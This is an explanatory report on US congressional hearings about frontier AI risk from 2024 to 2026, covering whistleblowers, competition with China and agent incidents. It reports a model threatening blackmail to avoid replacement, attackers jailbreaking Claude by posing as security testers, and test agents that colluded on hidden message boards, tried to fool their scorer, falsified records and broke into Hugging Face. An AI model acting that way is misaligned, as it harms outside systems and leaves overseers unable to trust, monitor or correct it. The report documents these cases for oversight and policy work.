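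He also said that OpenAI was reluctant to adopt security measures that would slow its researchers down, because one of its goals was to maintain "research velocity". According to him, staff often promised customers a release date before deciding how much safety work to do, and office politics affected that decision. This matches Toner's account of launches. On the Superalignment team, he and his colleagues had to work out their methods as they went along, which he found "terrifying" given what might go wrong.

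Other parts of his testimony went beyond what he had seen. He told senators that OpenAI's o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI announced o1 a few days before the hearing, about seven months after he resigned, so he must have relied on published results or other people. OpenAI also disbanded Superalignment after he left. He said the same pressures affected every AI company, but this was an inference, since he spoke from experience of only one.

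He doubted that OpenAI would be ready for AGI, which he thought could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said the company would have to secure its models so that nobody could steal one before it knew what the model could do. It would also need a defence against jailbreaking, in which users get a model to give help that its developer has forbidden. He said every system at the time was vulnerable to this, so a company whose model could help build a biological weapon had no reliable way to offer it to customers for harmless work.

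Supervision was the hardest problem. A sufficiently capable model might learn to fool the people whose ratings guided its training, or hide bad behaviour until after its release. Both risks are reasons to think existing methods were inadequate. Whether OpenAI could improve them in time depended on how soon AGI arrived, which Saunders could only forecast.

Saunders asked for a clear point of contact in government and legal protection for employees who used it. He told Blumenthal that employees needed to reach someone who would understand their concerns and could act on them. He also wanted independent testers to examine models before and after release and share the results, but he did not say in his statement who would receive them. He also called for an independent body to oversee the industry.

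Later he explained that developers would face extra requirements only once the tests found that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, and that they would know those requirements in advance. Otherwise, he said, a company might find a serious problem at the last minute, after spending billions of dollars on a model, with no settled rules about what to do. He thought this approach would protect innovation, because a major AI disaster might damage the industry as Chernobyl had damaged nuclear power.

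### OpenAI's position

OpenAI had no representative on the panel, so Hawley used Altman's earlier testimony to present the company's position. Altman had said that before releasing any new system, OpenAI tested it extensively, brought in outside experts for reviews and audits, improved the system's behaviour and set up monitoring. Hawley asked Toner whether that was accurate.

Toner replied that Altman's description of the company's work could be accurate. Her concern was how much testing was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had. A company could involve its safety team from the start of a project, or give the team a nearly finished product a few weeks before launch, and Altman's description would fit both.

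OpenAI could also point to improvements such as its Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding which safeguards they need. Toner praised the idea but said people had raised concerns about how well OpenAI followed it, and that the expert hired to run the work had since moved to another role. OpenAI and Anthropic had also recently agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body within NIST, examine their models before and after release. Toner and Mitchell welcomed the agreement, though neither knew its details.

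Saunders expected the company to answer his criticisms by saying it was improving, but he and other former employees doubted that it would improve fast enough. The testing Altman described did not address Saunders's claim about theft, because a thoroughly tested model can still be poorly protected.

### Mitchell: study the data before training on it

Mitchell, who by then worked at the AI company Hugging Face, was most concerned that developers knew so little about their training data. In *Written Testimony*, Mitchell (2024) recalled showing an early system photographs of an oil storage terminal explosion that had injured dozens of people. The system's output described the explosion as great, because its training data was mostly cheerful.

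She wanted researchers to develop a science of how training data affects a model's behaviour. They would change the data in controlled ways, see how the resulting model changed and repeat the experiment with larger models. She told senators that bakers know what an extra egg does to a cake, but AI developers had no such understanding of their training data. With that understanding, they could predict some dangers before training a model. For example, a model trained on hacking instructions can probably help someone hack. Companies had shown little interest in this work, so she asked for federal research grants and for rules requiring companies to document their data.

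Mitchell thought this approach would also reduce extreme risks, such as a model using weapons while lying about it, because she expected such behaviour mainly where the training data contained something similar. She acknowledged that researchers disagreed about whether models can do things that have no close match in their data. If they can, a model trained on carefully selected data could still find new ways to deceive its supervisors, as Saunders worried, and developers would still need to test the finished model.

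She advised testers to look beyond average scores. A cancer detector might perform well overall but miss many cancers in women. To detect this, testers should report results for women separately and check recall, the share of actual cancers that the system finds. She warned Congress against simply requiring "accuracy" in a law, because accuracy is only one measure and often the wrong one.

At Google, Mitchell had helped invent model cards, documents that describe what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. She created them partly because Google rewarded staff for launching things, and a card was something they could launch. She now wanted companies to document each stage of their work, from preparing the data to deployment. For large systems, developers would have to show that they had researched foreseeable harms before they started building. They would consider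 both intended and unintended uses and people, including malicious users and people the system might affect without their choice. Auditors bound by confidentiality could check anything a company had good reason to keep private.

She preferred requiring companies to demonstrate certain things about their systems over telling them how to build those systems. For instance, a ban on inferring people's gender might make it harder to check whether a system discriminates against women, while a requirement to demonstrate fair results would leave developers free to find the best method.

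Mitchell's account of incentives at a different company supported Toner's and Saunders's. She said that staff who prevented a disaster could not prove it would have happened, so they won fewer promotions and rarely rose high enough to change how the company worked. Harris said that when he worked at Facebook, an acquaintance told him that people on safety teams had nothing to put in their performance reviews.

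### Harris: binding rules and labels for synthetic media

Harris (2024), in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, said he had worked on civic integrity and responsible AI teams at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023. Neither team still existed by the time of the hearing. He opposed relying on voluntary promises because a company that behaves responsibly can lose business to one that does not. In 2018, Facebook reduced the number of viral videos it showed and lost that audience to TikTok. Facebook and Instagram later promoted similar videos to win it back. An AI company that delayed a model for safety reasons would run a similar risk.

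Harris wanted Congress to make AI companies legally responsible for their products and require them to obtain licences and mark the content their systems generate. Such marks record the content's provenance, or where it came from. A visible label is simple, but anyone can crop it out of a picture. A watermark hidden in the pixels is harder to remove. A company can also store a digital fingerprint of each item in a database and use it to recognise copies. Mitchell also supported such measures, but wrote that invisible watermarks able to survive editing were still a research problem. Companies therefore could not yet have reliably complied with a law requiring marks that are hard to remove.

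Like Bengio, he was wary of open release, and he opposed any exemption for open-weight models. He gave the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. He said its developers had trained it on thousands of images of child sexual abuse. The company that published it removed its copy in 2024, but other versions remained on Hugging Face, Mitchell's employer. Mitchell, testifying in a personal capacity, said she had not known this. She said that looking for such images in training data might break the law, and asked for the government's help. She also favoured intermediate levels of access, such as making users identify themselves or complete training before they could download a risky model.

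Harris had helped write two California bills on election deepfakes that were awaiting the governor's signature. He told senators that technology companies often supported regulation in public while their lobbyists worked to weaken it in private. He said one method was to have legislators replace "shall" with "may", sometimes at the last minute, which can make a mandatory rule voluntary. Lobbyists sometimes worked through industry groups rather than for a named company. Organizations that sponsored ambitious bills were also told to weaken them, sometimes over several rounds.

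Harris had seen this firsthand, but he did not name a company or quote an altered clause, so senators could not check his account against a particular bill. He attached public statements in which chief executives called for regulation, which senators could compare with lobbyists' private requests. He believed Congress had to act because a state, especially California with its budget deficit, could not easily afford to run a licensing system.

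### Why whistleblower law left a gap

American whistleblower laws generally protect people who report illegal conduct. In 2024, few rules governed how companies built and tested frontier models, so many of the practices that worried the witnesses were lawful. Toner told senators that it was therefore very unclear whether existing protections applied to people who reported them. Saunders asked for a law that would also cover reports of suspected harm to society.

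In a hypothetical case, an engineer who tests models at a frontier lab finds that a new model gives worryingly good answers about growing dangerous viruses. She estimates that her team needs six weeks to find out how much it could help an attacker. The sales staff have promised customers a release in two weeks, and her managers keep that date. The company has broken no rule, because no federal law requires the longer test.

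She could complain inside the company, but the people who heard her might be the ones who chose the date. The Securities and Exchange Commission protects people who report breaches of financial law, which might help if the company had misled investors about its testing, but she would have to guess whether her case qualified before she took the risk. Scientists at the AI Safety Institute might understand her evidence, but she would have no clear legal protection for giving it to them. If she went to a journalist, the company might sue her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. If she resigned to speak, exit terms like those Saunders described could cost her a large part of her earnings.

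A broader law might still fail to protect a whistleblower's job. Most American employees work at will, so an employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. Mitchell wrote that companies could easily punish a whistleblower and claim another reason, which as far as she could tell made existing protections "virtually meaningless". She added that employees often did not know when they were allowed to speak. She suggested that companies explain this when people join, and that an agency answer hypothetical questions from employees who are unsure.

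Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account of the hearing, argues that special protections for AI workers matter most while regulation lags behind the technology. A law creating these protections would have to define which dangers workers could report, since researchers often disagree about risk and companies have legitimate secrets. The right-to-warn letter partly dealt with this problem by asking employees to use confidential channels first. In 2025, senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

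Toner told Blumenthal that the need for such protection went "hand in hand with the lack of other rules". If Congress had required the six-week test, releasing the model without it would have been illegal, and the engineer would have had a violation to report.

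## Who testified from early 2025 to mid-2026?

Republicans controlled both chambers of the Congress that began in January 2025, so they chose the subjects of its hearings. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that anyone could download. On 8 April a House Science subcommittee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive" on the risks to national security and data privacy, according to the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review*. For about the next year, committees mostly asked how the United States could stay ahead of China and defend itself against attacks that used AI. People from frontier labs still testified, but they asked for different things than in 2023.

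### Altman turns against prior approval

On 8 May 2025, Altman testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". The other witnesses were Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. All four represented companies that sell AI or the computing power behind it.

Two years earlier, Altman had proposed a federal licensing agency. This time the chair, Ted Cruz, asked what would happen if the United States followed Europe and made developers get government approval in advance. Altman said that would be "disastrous". He still wanted some regulation, but he was now more worried about it going too far and favoured a single, light federal framework.

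These positions don't strictly contradict each other, because Cruz was describing heavy-handed approval for AI in general, while Altman's licence would have applied only above a certain level of capability. But a licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not use the question to defend a narrower form.

### Hearings on competition and government use

Most of the other hearings had no witness who specialised in severe risks from AI. *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2025), the printed record of a hearing on 5 June, lists five witnesses: the head of a national-security think tank, the founders of two technology companies, a free-market policy analyst and the security expert Bruce Schneier. The hearing was about how agencies could use AI. Democrats interrupted it with a motion to subpoena Elon Musk about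 his work in government.

Representative Scott Perry entered a safety report by Apollo Research into the record. Apollo tests whether AI models will deceive people in pursuit of a goal. Nobody from the group was there to explain the findings or answer questions, and its chief executive first testified at one of the main hearings in September 2026.

A House Oversight subcommittee met on 17 September 2025 to discuss the future of AI. *Shaping Tomorrow* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2025) lists the witnesses, who came from a technology trade association and two think tanks. One of them, the economist Samuel Hammond, cited safety researchers at METR, who had found that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. OpenAI's latest model at the time could do tasks that take engineers 2 hours and 17 minutes, so after two more doublings, in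 8 to 14 months, agents would be able to complete tasks that take a full working day.

Hammond also warned that AI might soon speed up the research that produces better AI. He wanted the government to monitor frontier models in real time and called this a national security imperative. A think tank economist could report METR's results, but METR's staff would have been better able to explain how reliable the trend was.

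Helen Toner testified again on 7 May 2025, before the House Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on intellectual property and AI (House Committee on the Judiciary, 2025). This hearing was about protecting American trade secrets in an AI arms race, whereas eight months earlier she had answered questions about OpenAI's conduct.

Later hearings also covered AI competition with China. In December, Chhabra (2025), a former White House official who had joined Anthropic, compared American and Chinese strengths in AI for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on chip sales to China on 14 January 2026, a witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank, gave the testimony in FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026).

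In April the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on Chinese theft of American AI. *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement* lists three witnesses, all from think tanks and policy groups. One of them, Mahmood (2026), drew on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic's accounts of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a better model's answers. The companies had supplied much of the evidence, but members could not question them about it at the hearing.

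### Clark and Beall on China and loss of control

The same committee had paid more attention to loss of control the previous summer. *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (House Select Committee on China, 2025) lists three witnesses for the hearing on 25 June 2025: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group; and Thomas Mahnken, who headed a defence think tank. Clark had once led policy at OpenAI, which made him a former frontier-lab employee, but he was there to speak for Anthropic. Beall had helped to launch the Pentagon's AI centre and co-founded a company that worked on the security of frontier models.

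Beall told members that the United States was in two races with China. The first was a familiar contest for commercial and military advantage, which he thought America could win. The second was to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. He described this race as humanity against time, because people might lose control of such a system whichever country built it.

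In his written statement, Beall (2025) compared the danger to the Cuban missile crisis and argued that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived". He suggested that a treaty with China might be necessary. He was more cautious at the hearing, where he proposed only a "narrow dialogue" if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, and any agreement would depend on finding ways to verify it (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, hearing transcript, 2025).

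Beall also asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure the risks of people losing control of AI and of AI being turned into a weapon, a request that was not in his written statement. When Representative Nathaniel Moran asked him for a red line, Beall chose the point at which an AI system could do its own research and build its successors. He said the government would need to be testing systems by then.

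Beall wanted tighter controls on chips as well. He cited an estimate that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced chips, worth roughly $2 billion, into China in 2024. Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips through cloud services. He pointed out that even a perfect ban on chip sales would not stop China from downloading an open American model and running it on chips it already had.

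Clark (2025) argued in *Testimony of Jack Clark* that winning the AI race was necessary but not enough, because "we have to get safety right". He thought companies might be able to build AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by late 2026 or early 2027. He divided the risks into misuse by people and accidents in which a system does something its makers did not intend.

Clark's example of an accident came from an Anthropic experiment. Researchers had the company's Claude Opus 4 model act as an assistant at a fictional company, with access to emails. The emails implied that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive let it stay. Clark stressed that the situation was extreme and that nobody had seen this behaviour in the real world, but he said models from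 every major lab behaved similarly in tests.

Clark concluded that the United States could manage this risk at home but not in China. His evidence for the first claim was thin, since the behaviour had appeared in American models in the experiment. When Representative Neal Dunn asked whether he should be worried, Clark said no, because companies do this research, publish it and increasingly share it with government. Publishing the research makes the behaviour known, but Clark described no method that had removed it.

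He had better evidence that DeepSeek took fewer precautions. Anthropic put 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons to an updated version of R1, which refused to answer 4 of them. Two Claude models refused more, 13 and 12, but still answered about half.

DeepSeek's model was also about six months behind in most of Anthropic's tests. In one test, models had to speed up the training of another AI model. The updated R1 achieved a median improvement of 8.5%, compared with 200% for Claude Opus 4 and 400% for an experienced engineer. Clark (2025) wrote that September in *Questions for the Record* that the R1 models did not create materially new national security risks. The danger was therefore mainly that a later Chinese model might be more capable and still have few safeguards.

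Clark therefore asked first for stronger controls on exports of advanced chips, and on some model weights, to keep China from catching up. He also asked Congress to fund testing of models, including for behaviour like the blackmail, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute within NIST. Finally, he wanted federal agencies, especially the intelligence services, to adopt AI faster; Anthropic already sold them a version of Claude.

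### Graham on the espionage campaign

Five months later, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. In response, three Republican chairs invited Anthropic, Google and the security company Quantum Xchange to testify, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). They addressed the Anthropic letter to Amodei, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025).

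The company sent Logan Graham, who led the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The House Committee on Homeland Security's event page, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025), dates the hearing to 17 December and lists three other witnesses: Royal Hansen of Google, Eddy Zervigon of Quantum Xchange and the cybersecurity investor Michael Coates.

Graham's account is in the printed record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The attackers picked about 30 targets, and Claude surveyed their networks, searched for weaknesses with ordinary security software and tried to break in. Where it got in, it looked for valuable information and sorted it by how useful it would be to an intelligence service. People reviewed the results and approved the main steps. Anthropic estimated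 that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, which let one human operator do what would normally take a team of ten.

The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by telling it they were running legitimate security tests. They also divided the work among many accounts, so each task looked harmless by itself. Anthropic took up to two weeks from the first confirmed attack to detect them, then banned the accounts and warned the victims over the next ten days.

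Graham acknowledged that most of the break-ins failed and that none used a technique new to security experts, but the attack mattered because of its speed and scale. He also acknowledged that Claude's output sometimes included made-up passwords or false reports of success, so the operators had to check it.

Graham said Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese Communist Party sponsored the group because the targets matched the party's known interests, the attackers hid their tracks with sophisticated infrastructure, and they kept Chinese office hours, including lunch breaks and national holidays. Members had to take most of this on trust because Anthropic held the records, and Graham called the ten-person comparison preliminary. Hansen offered some support for the wider trend, saying Google had found malicious software in active use that used AI models to write or disguise its code during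 an attack.

Graham asked for three things to happen immediately:

- **Testing.** Congress would write CAISI into law and expand its rapid tests of models for abilities that affect national security.
- **Sharing information.** The government and frontier labs would have better channels for warning each other about attackers, like those that already exist for power companies and other critical infrastructure.
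- **Help for defenders.** AI companies would make their models more useful for finding and fixing security flaws, and give defenders access to them.

He also pressed for limits on chip exports. He argued that Chinese operators had to use an American model because American models were the best available, which allowed Anthropic to detect the attack and stop it. If China had equally good models of its own, he said, "we simply won't see the attacks coming". This is a reasonable case for keeping the lead, but an American company's safeguards also failed against a determined attacker in this incident, and export controls do nothing about that.

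### The cybersecurity hearing of June 2026

By the following spring, Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Members heard much of what they were told about it in private. CyberScoop reports that House members attended closed briefings, including one that Graham helped lead. A person who was there said members of both parties focused on keeping America's advantage in computing power.

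The House cybersecurity subcommittee held the public hearing on 4 June 2026. Its chair, Andy Ogles, described a model "judged too dangerous to release publicly" that about 50 large companies had received so they could repair flaws first. Two days earlier, President Trump had ordered officials to design a voluntary system for giving the government early access to such models.

*House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists four witnesses: Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, Sandra Joyce of Google, the security entrepreneur Jack Cable, and Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. Meserole was the closest to a safety specialist, but he represented an association whose members were Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He told the subcommittee that he had not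 come "to advocate for particular policies".

He did suggest some measures, such as better tests and clearer antitrust guidance so that rival companies could share warnings. He also said that the new models' hacking skills matched forecasts made more than a year earlier and should not have surprised anyone. Cable gave evidence that giving defenders these tools might not be enough. He said Anthropic had used Mythos to find and report 1,500 flaws, but the owners of the affected software had fixed only 6% of them.

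### How safety requests became security requests

In 2023, Amodei asked Congress for chip controls and mandatory safety tests. Anthropic's witnesses in 2025 still wanted the chip controls, but the tests they described were voluntary. Clark noted in his written testimony that under its agreement with the government, Anthropic "retains full autonomy" over whether and when to release a model.

Representative Ro Khanna asked Clark whether some high-risk systems should have to undergo a minimum set of third-party checks. Clark answered that it was "too early" and that government and industry first had to agree on good tests, which he wanted within a year. In 2023, Amodei had not wanted to wait for better tests. There is a sound argument for settling the tests first, since a law cannot sensibly require companies to pass tests that nobody trusts. But Clark expected extremely powerful AI by late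 2026 or early 2027, so on his own timetable Congress would have had between six months and a year to turn the tests into binding rules.

Clark was also inconsistent about whether safety conflicts with speed. He told Representative Dusty Johnson that he had so far seen no trade-off between the two, and compared safety features to the seat belts and airbags that help to sell cars. He then said that Khanna's question about mandatory checks illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible".

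National security concerns also changed where witnesses wanted testing to happen. Bengio had wanted secure laboratories in several countries. Beall proposed a classified American programme, and Clark, in written answers, asked for CAISI to have permanent legal authority, more technical staff and access to classified computing facilities. Classified testing would stop developers from training their models to pass a known test, and it could draw on intelligence agencies' knowledge of weapons, which companies lack. It would also make it harder for outside researchers and the public to learn what the tests had found.

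In their opening statements and written testimony, Clark, Beall and Graham did not ask for licences, new liability rules, power to recall a model or protection for whistleblowers, as earlier witnesses had. Graham came closest to proposing a rule for developers, with "light-touch guardrails" under which the largest companies would disclose their safety tests and results. The three witnesses' other proposals were mostly aimed at foreign rivals and attackers, and the rest would give the government more information. If an American model behaved like the one in Clark's blackmail experiment, chip controls would be irrelevant, and a government tester could report the problem but could not stop the release.

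Licensing came up once more, when Representative Haley Stevens asked Clark in a written question whether Congress should consider "guardrails or licensing structures" for open models that posed national security risks. Clark replied that the government should be able to test frontier models, whether open or closed, and did not mention licences.

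## What did the witnesses of September 2026 ask for?

The Senate hearing of 30 September 2026 dealt mainly with an incident that July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, where developers store and share models and code. Hugging Face is a real company, unlike the one in the blackmail case that Clark described to the House in 2025. Because the hearing focused on this incident, its witnesses paid more attention to American developers than those of 2025 had. They asked for public reporting of incidents, outside researchers inside the companies, less computing power for AI research and new rules on who pays when an agent does damage.

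### The Hugging Face incident and Hawley's inquiry

In early July, OpenAI ran a large set of cybersecurity tests. Each agent had to break into a piece of practice software and retrieve a hidden item as proof. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that some tasks were impossible by mistake, and that agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board.

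The agents wrongly expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and fail any that had cheated. Hundreds of them worked together on ways to fool it, and some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. About 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal the answers. Their written reasoning shows they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway. They also tried to falsify their own records, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

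In late July, OpenAI disclosed the break-in. It later said the models had also got into accounts on four other public services, though it found no evidence of wider effects there, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. On 9 September, Senator Hawley sent Altman a letter opening an investigation and asking for documents by 1 October, the day after the hearing.

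Hawley's most serious accusation was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* quotes him calling this "reckless". Agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, but the outside investigators did not establish when OpenAI found out. Proving the accusation therefore depended on documents only the company could supply.

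That same week Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving the AI industry and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to advance AI without acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, publicly called him "correct" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. In his letter, Hawley cited such warnings from three Anthropic researchers and said he would also look into the dangers of the wider industry.

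Neither Coxon nor anyone from a frontier lab was on the Senate panel. Altman had declined Hawley's invitation. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had received the invitation only the Friday before, five days ahead of the hearing, and that its staff had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks (*Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The five witnesses testified under oath. Only Painter's organisation had investigated the incident from inside OpenAI, under terms the company set.

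### Painter: disclose capabilities, safeguards and incidents

In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) first told senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems do. He testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, according to Liu. The figure in the investigators' report is "tens of thousands". The sources agree that 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 took part in the attack. Those 1,200 are about 12% of Painter's total and a smaller share of the report's.

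Painter also told senators that the agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating and that the break-in was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious effort. He said agents could now complete tasks that take human experts days. They work so fast and in such numbers that people often cannot supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to watch other AI systems.

METR's own investigation had the same problem. The team was two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they had to leave much of the reading to AI. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) explains that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. They did not notice the model lying about what it had read, but they were "not confident we would have detected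 it".

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It first planned for Wijk and colleagues to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice to answer questions they had raised and fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days. They mostly studied the week from 7 to 13 July. Their remit excluded earlier incidents during training, a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans for preventing another one. They could not question the unreleased model that, according to Hawley's letter, was involved in 95% of the attack activity.

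OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators said they had noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

They also explained why they might have softened their report. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators worried that a harsh report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They said these concerns had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their findings. Their candour makes the report more credible. It also shows a drawback of voluntary access, because a company can refuse to let the same people back.

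Painter asked the government and AI companies to tell the public more about what frontier models can do, how well safeguards work, and when agents behave in ways nobody wanted. Krishnan reports that several senators supported more public reporting of incidents. One of them, Andy Kim, the subcommittee's ranking member, was concerned that nobody outside the companies knew how many incidents there had been.

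A legal duty to report would help with that, because under a voluntary system the company that discloses the most can look the most dangerous. But Congress would have to define an incident. If the definition covered only successful attacks on outsiders, it would have missed the message boards that agents were using in May, two months before the break-in. If it covered every attempt by an agent to cheat on a test, regulators might receive more reports than they could read.

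### Hobbhahn: put independent evaluators inside the companies

In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, Hobbhahn (2026) uses "scheming" for the deception that Apollo Research tests for, in which a model also conceals its capabilities and intentions. He compares such a model to an insider threat because it appears to help its users while working against them. He writes that, until recently, people had discussed this danger only in thought experiments.

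Hobbhahn argued that AI was advancing faster than researchers were learning to control it. His clearest evidence came from a test in which Anthropic's Claude models had to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made the code 3 times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast by April 2026. He also cited Anthropic's own measurement that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

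These figures are good evidence for the first half of Hobbhahn's argument. They don't measure how fast alignment research is advancing, and the field has no comparable measure of that. His evidence for the second half was that particular methods of catching a scheming model were becoming less effective.

One of these is testing. Models increasingly recognise when developers are testing them, so good behaviour in a test may not show how they behave at other times. Another is reading a model's chain of thought, the notes in which it works through a problem before it acts. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before people could no longer understand such notes, Hobbhahn answered "minus 12 months". He explained that a year earlier researchers had studied an OpenAI model that did not reason entirely in English, and that people could not fully follow its reasoning. Developers could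 train a second model to translate, but he called that "a very brittle solution" because they would have to trust the translator.

The Hugging Face investigation shows what developers would lose if agents reasoned in a form that nobody could read. The investigators learned why agents had joined the attack by reading their chains of thought. Without readable reasoning, they would have had to guess from the agents' actions and messages.

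Hobbhahn's main request was for a law requiring embedded evaluations. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, describes these as tests by qualified independent researchers who have the same access as employees throughout a model's development. Hobbhahn also wanted developers to have to:

- monitor and control their agents in ways that prevent harm, during training and testing as well as after release
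- keep chains of thought that people can read

His last recommendation was to make AI training more like other kinds of engineering, so that developers could predict when a model might misbehave.

Embedded evaluations would fill a gap in the main safeguard Amodei proposed in 2023, which was testing models before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's internal tests, and the model most involved had not been released. A developer could obey a rule about releases and still have an incident like this one. Amodei also wanted checks at points during training, but Hobbhahn's evaluators would be present all the time. With employee-level access, they might have found the message boards in May, although OpenAI itself had full access and did not prevent the attack.

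The proposal leaves open who would pay the evaluators and who would decide whether they are qualified. Evaluators would also see trade secrets, so a company would want to control what they publish, as OpenAI did with METR. An embedded evaluator who needs the developer's permission to warn a regulator would add little to the company's own safety staff.

### Kokotajlo: why misbehaviour may become harder to see

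Kokotajlo said he had left OpenAI partly because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. At the hearing he talked mostly about what would happen if companies handed AI research over to AI. He told senators that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to do this, that AI already wrote almost all of their code, and that it might take over the research within a few years.

About a thousand agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and Kokotajlo expected automated research to involve groups hundreds of times larger. People today direct AI systems roughly as a manager directs employees. He forecast that they would become more like the board of directors of a company made up entirely of AI, and would depend on AI-written explanations to know what was going on. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who had written that he barely looked at code any more and struggled to engage closely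 with his models' explanations.

Kokotajlo gave three reasons why developers would become worse at noticing misbehaviour. The first was that models can increasingly detect when people are testing them, so he thought test results would soon provide almost no evidence about how models would act in new situations. He pointed out that the agents in the July incident had received some alignment training and had "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests.

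The second reason was that chains of thought were becoming less useful for monitoring. The third was that models were becoming better than people at hacking, so a misaligned model might be able to destroy or falsify evidence of what it had done.

The July incident only partly supports the third reason. Agents did falsify some records, but on a small scale and to fool an automated scorer. This shows that agents will tamper with evidence to improve their results. It is weaker evidence that they would hide a long-term plan from the people who run them. Kokotajlo worried that in a year or two, when agents would be much more capable, nobody would be able to tell the difference. He said the science of alignment was more like psychology than engineering, and that companies could easily mistake a temporary fix for a solution.

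He first asked for much more transparency. He objected that OpenAI had let METR examine only one of several incidents, and compared this to asking someone to investigate a death at Jurassic Park without letting them ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. According to LaCasse, he wanted companies to give outsiders incident logs, the amount of computing power they devote to alignment and control research, and information that would help people measure and predict how fast AI is improving.

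Kokotajlo also wanted companies to use less of their computing power for AI research. He said recent estimates suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic each used around half of it for research and development. Cutting this to, for example, 10% would slow the race to automate research. The rest could serve customers, support safety research and lower prices.

### What a 10% limit would do, and how to check it

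Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 50 for AI research and development. If it cuts research and development to 10 units and moves the other 40 to its other uses, research and development loses 80% of its compute and the other uses grow by 80%, from 50 units to 90. The total stays the same, so the company does not have to shut down any chips.

The effect on the speed of progress is harder to work out. If the speed were proportional to research compute, progress would slow by 80%. But researchers with fewer chips would drop their least promising experiments first, so progress would probably slow by less. If the speed were proportional to the square root of research compute, for instance, progress would slow by about 55%.

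A limit on the share also lets research grow as a company buys more chips. The table assumes that the company's total doubles every year, but only to simplify the arithmetic.

| Years from now | Total compute | Research at 50% | Research at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 400 | 200 | 40 |
| 3 | 800 | 400 | 80 |

With the 10% limit, research compute returns to its present level of 50 units after about two years and four months, when the total reaches 500. It then keeps growing, but stays that much time behind where it would have been without the limit. If total compute tripled every year, the delay would be about a year and a half. Better algorithms would let researchers do more with the same chips, so research would regain its present strength sooner.

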